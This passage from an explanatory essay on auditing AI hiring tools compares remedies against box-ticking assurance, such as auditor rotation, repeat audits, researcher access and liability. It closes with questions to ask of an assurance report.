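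Deployers could set up something similar without a new law. For example, ten employers that use the CV tool could each pay £1,000 into a fund that chooses the assurance firm. An audit costs £8,000, and the remaining £2,000 pays for a second firm to repeat one audit in four. If a repeat audit detects a false report four times out of five, any false report has a 20% chance of being caught. Each employer pays an eighth of what it would pay to commission an audit alone. The hard part is organising ten companies that may compete to hire the same supervisors, and the developer still has to cooperate.

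*Rotation* requires the client to change auditors after a set period. The EU generally requires listed companies to change their accounting firm after ten years, with some extensions, while the US requires the lead partner to step aside after five. Rotation leaves auditors with less future business to lose by reporting honestly, but every new firm has to learn the system. If that takes 20 hours of an 80-hour audit, it uses a quarter of all audit time when firms change every year and about 6% when they change every four years. Rotation does little on its own if the client picks the next firm, because the client can pick a more lenient one.

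Publishing the scope of an audit is much cheaper, because it takes only a page and most of the contents are not secret. But few people read that page, as HireVue's announcement suggests. A better rule would attach the scope to every public claim about the audit, for example "tested for office jobs, version 4.2, June 2026". This would cost almost nothing, and an honest developer would have little reason to refuse.

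Access for researchers whom the company didn't choose has better evidence behind it than most remedies. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published an audit of three companies' software for guessing a person's sex from a photograph. For *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini tested the companies again, along with two that the first audit had left out. These are the error rates for darker-skinned women:

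| Company | First audit | Second audit |
|---|---|---|
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three companies in the first audit had improved a lot, and the two that weren't in it were about as bad as those three had been. The companies weren't assigned to the first audit at random, and some may have tuned their software to the kind of photographs in the test. Even so, the result is rare evidence that an audit nobody had ordered led to better products.

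Anyone could test that software with a set of photographs. A hiring tool is harder to test, because researchers need an account and applicants' CVs are private. The developer would have to pay for secure access and some staff time, and promise not to sue researchers who follow the rules. It would also have to accept that some of the research would be poor. The AI Evaluator Forum letter recommends that frontier companies bring in several evaluators and let them publish their disagreements, which makes it harder for one friendly evaluator's conclusions to go unchallenged.

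Involving affected people in setting the criteria addresses another cause of box-ticking, the habit of checking whatever is easy to check. An evening with six past applicants might cost the Leeds company £1,000, including their pay. They could suggest a test that no engineer had thought of, such as whether a CV typed on a phone loses points. The six won't represent everyone, and they may object to the tool itself, as Amsterdam's Participation Council did to Smart Check. If a company consults applicants after signing the contract and changes nothing in response, the consultation is itself box-ticking.

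Making auditors liable for careless reports raises the cost of leniency, but firms would also raise their fees to pay for insurance, narrow the scope of their audits and fill reports with disclaimers. Small firms might leave the market. A cap on damages would protect them, but it could also remove the deterrent. If the contract caps damages at ten times an £8,000 fee, a firm with nothing else to lose would pay £80,000 even if its leniency were certain to be detected, which is less than the £150,000 it could expect to lose by being honest. Liability also doesn't deter everyone. Arthur Andersen, one of the world's largest accounting firms, had its whole business at stake when it approved the accounts of the energy company Enron, and it collapsed in 2002 after the scandal.

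No single remedy deals with all five causes. For a deployer, the obvious first step is to state the scope of the assurance alongside any public claim about it, because this costs little. Taking the choice of auditor away from the developer and repeating a sample of audits would probably achieve more, since those measures made up most of the reform that worked in Gujarat.

### Isn't a checklist better than nothing?

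A simple checklist can still catch neglect. If one of its questions had been "Who can change the cut-off, and when did they last do so?", the Leeds company would have quickly found out about its manager. Many organisations don't monitor their AI at all, and it would be bad advice to tell them to wait for a perfect audit.

The evidence on surgical checklists is mixed. In 2009 Alex Haynes and colleagues reported that deaths after surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8% when eight hospitals around the world introduced a 19-item safety checklist. Five years later David Urbach and colleagues studied 101 hospitals in Ontario, where the government had pushed hospitals to adopt surgical checklists. Deaths within 30 days went from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could easily be chance. The Ontario hospitals started with a lower death rate, so they had less room to improve. They also reported using the checklist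 in nearly every operation, but those reports don't show whether teams stopped and talked. Both studies compared outcomes before and after hospitals adopted a checklist, so other changes may have affected the results.

The wording of the questions probably makes a difference. It is easy to answer yes to "Do you have a policy on human oversight?", but somebody has to look up the answer to "How many low-scoring candidates did recruiters invite last month?" A client could accept the ready-made list of ten risks that DeepDelver describes without thinking about its own business.

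A checklist does harm when it replaces a better check or when somebody presents it as a better check than it is. For a hiring tool, a checklist is only a start, and the company shouldn't call it an audit.

### Questions to ask about an assurance report

Desai writes that executives choosing AI suppliers need to know who did an assessment, whether they had the right expertise, which safeguards they examined and what they left out. The AI lead in Leeds could ask the following, first of the report and then of the firm that wrote it:

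1. **Who chose the firm, and who paid it?** She should also ask about other business, recent jobs and pending job offers.
2. **Who set the scope, and did it change after testing began?** A scope that shrank halfway through may have shrunk around a fault.
3. **Does the scope match our use?** The version, the cut-off, the kind of job and the applicants should all be close to those in Leeds.
4. **What did the firm examine itself?** Reading a policy, interviewing a manager and testing 400 CVs are very different kinds of evidence.
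5. **What result would have counted as a failure?** If the firm can't say, the report is a description, and its favourable tone means little.
6. **How uncertain are the figures?** A ratio of 0.82 from a small sample may hide a serious gap.
7. **What couldn't the firm see or publish?** METR listed important evidence that it had to leave out of its report on Anthropic, and other firms could do the same.
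8. **Whom did the firm talk to?** If it met only the developer's staff, it probably knows little about recruiters or applicants.
9. **Who could change the report or stop its publication?** A right to correct factual errors is normal, but a veto isn't.
10. **Has anyone repeated any of the work?** A back-check by a second firm is worth more than a longer report from the first.
11. **What did the developer fix, and what would make the report out of date?** For the CV tool, the second answer should include any new version and any change in the cut-off.
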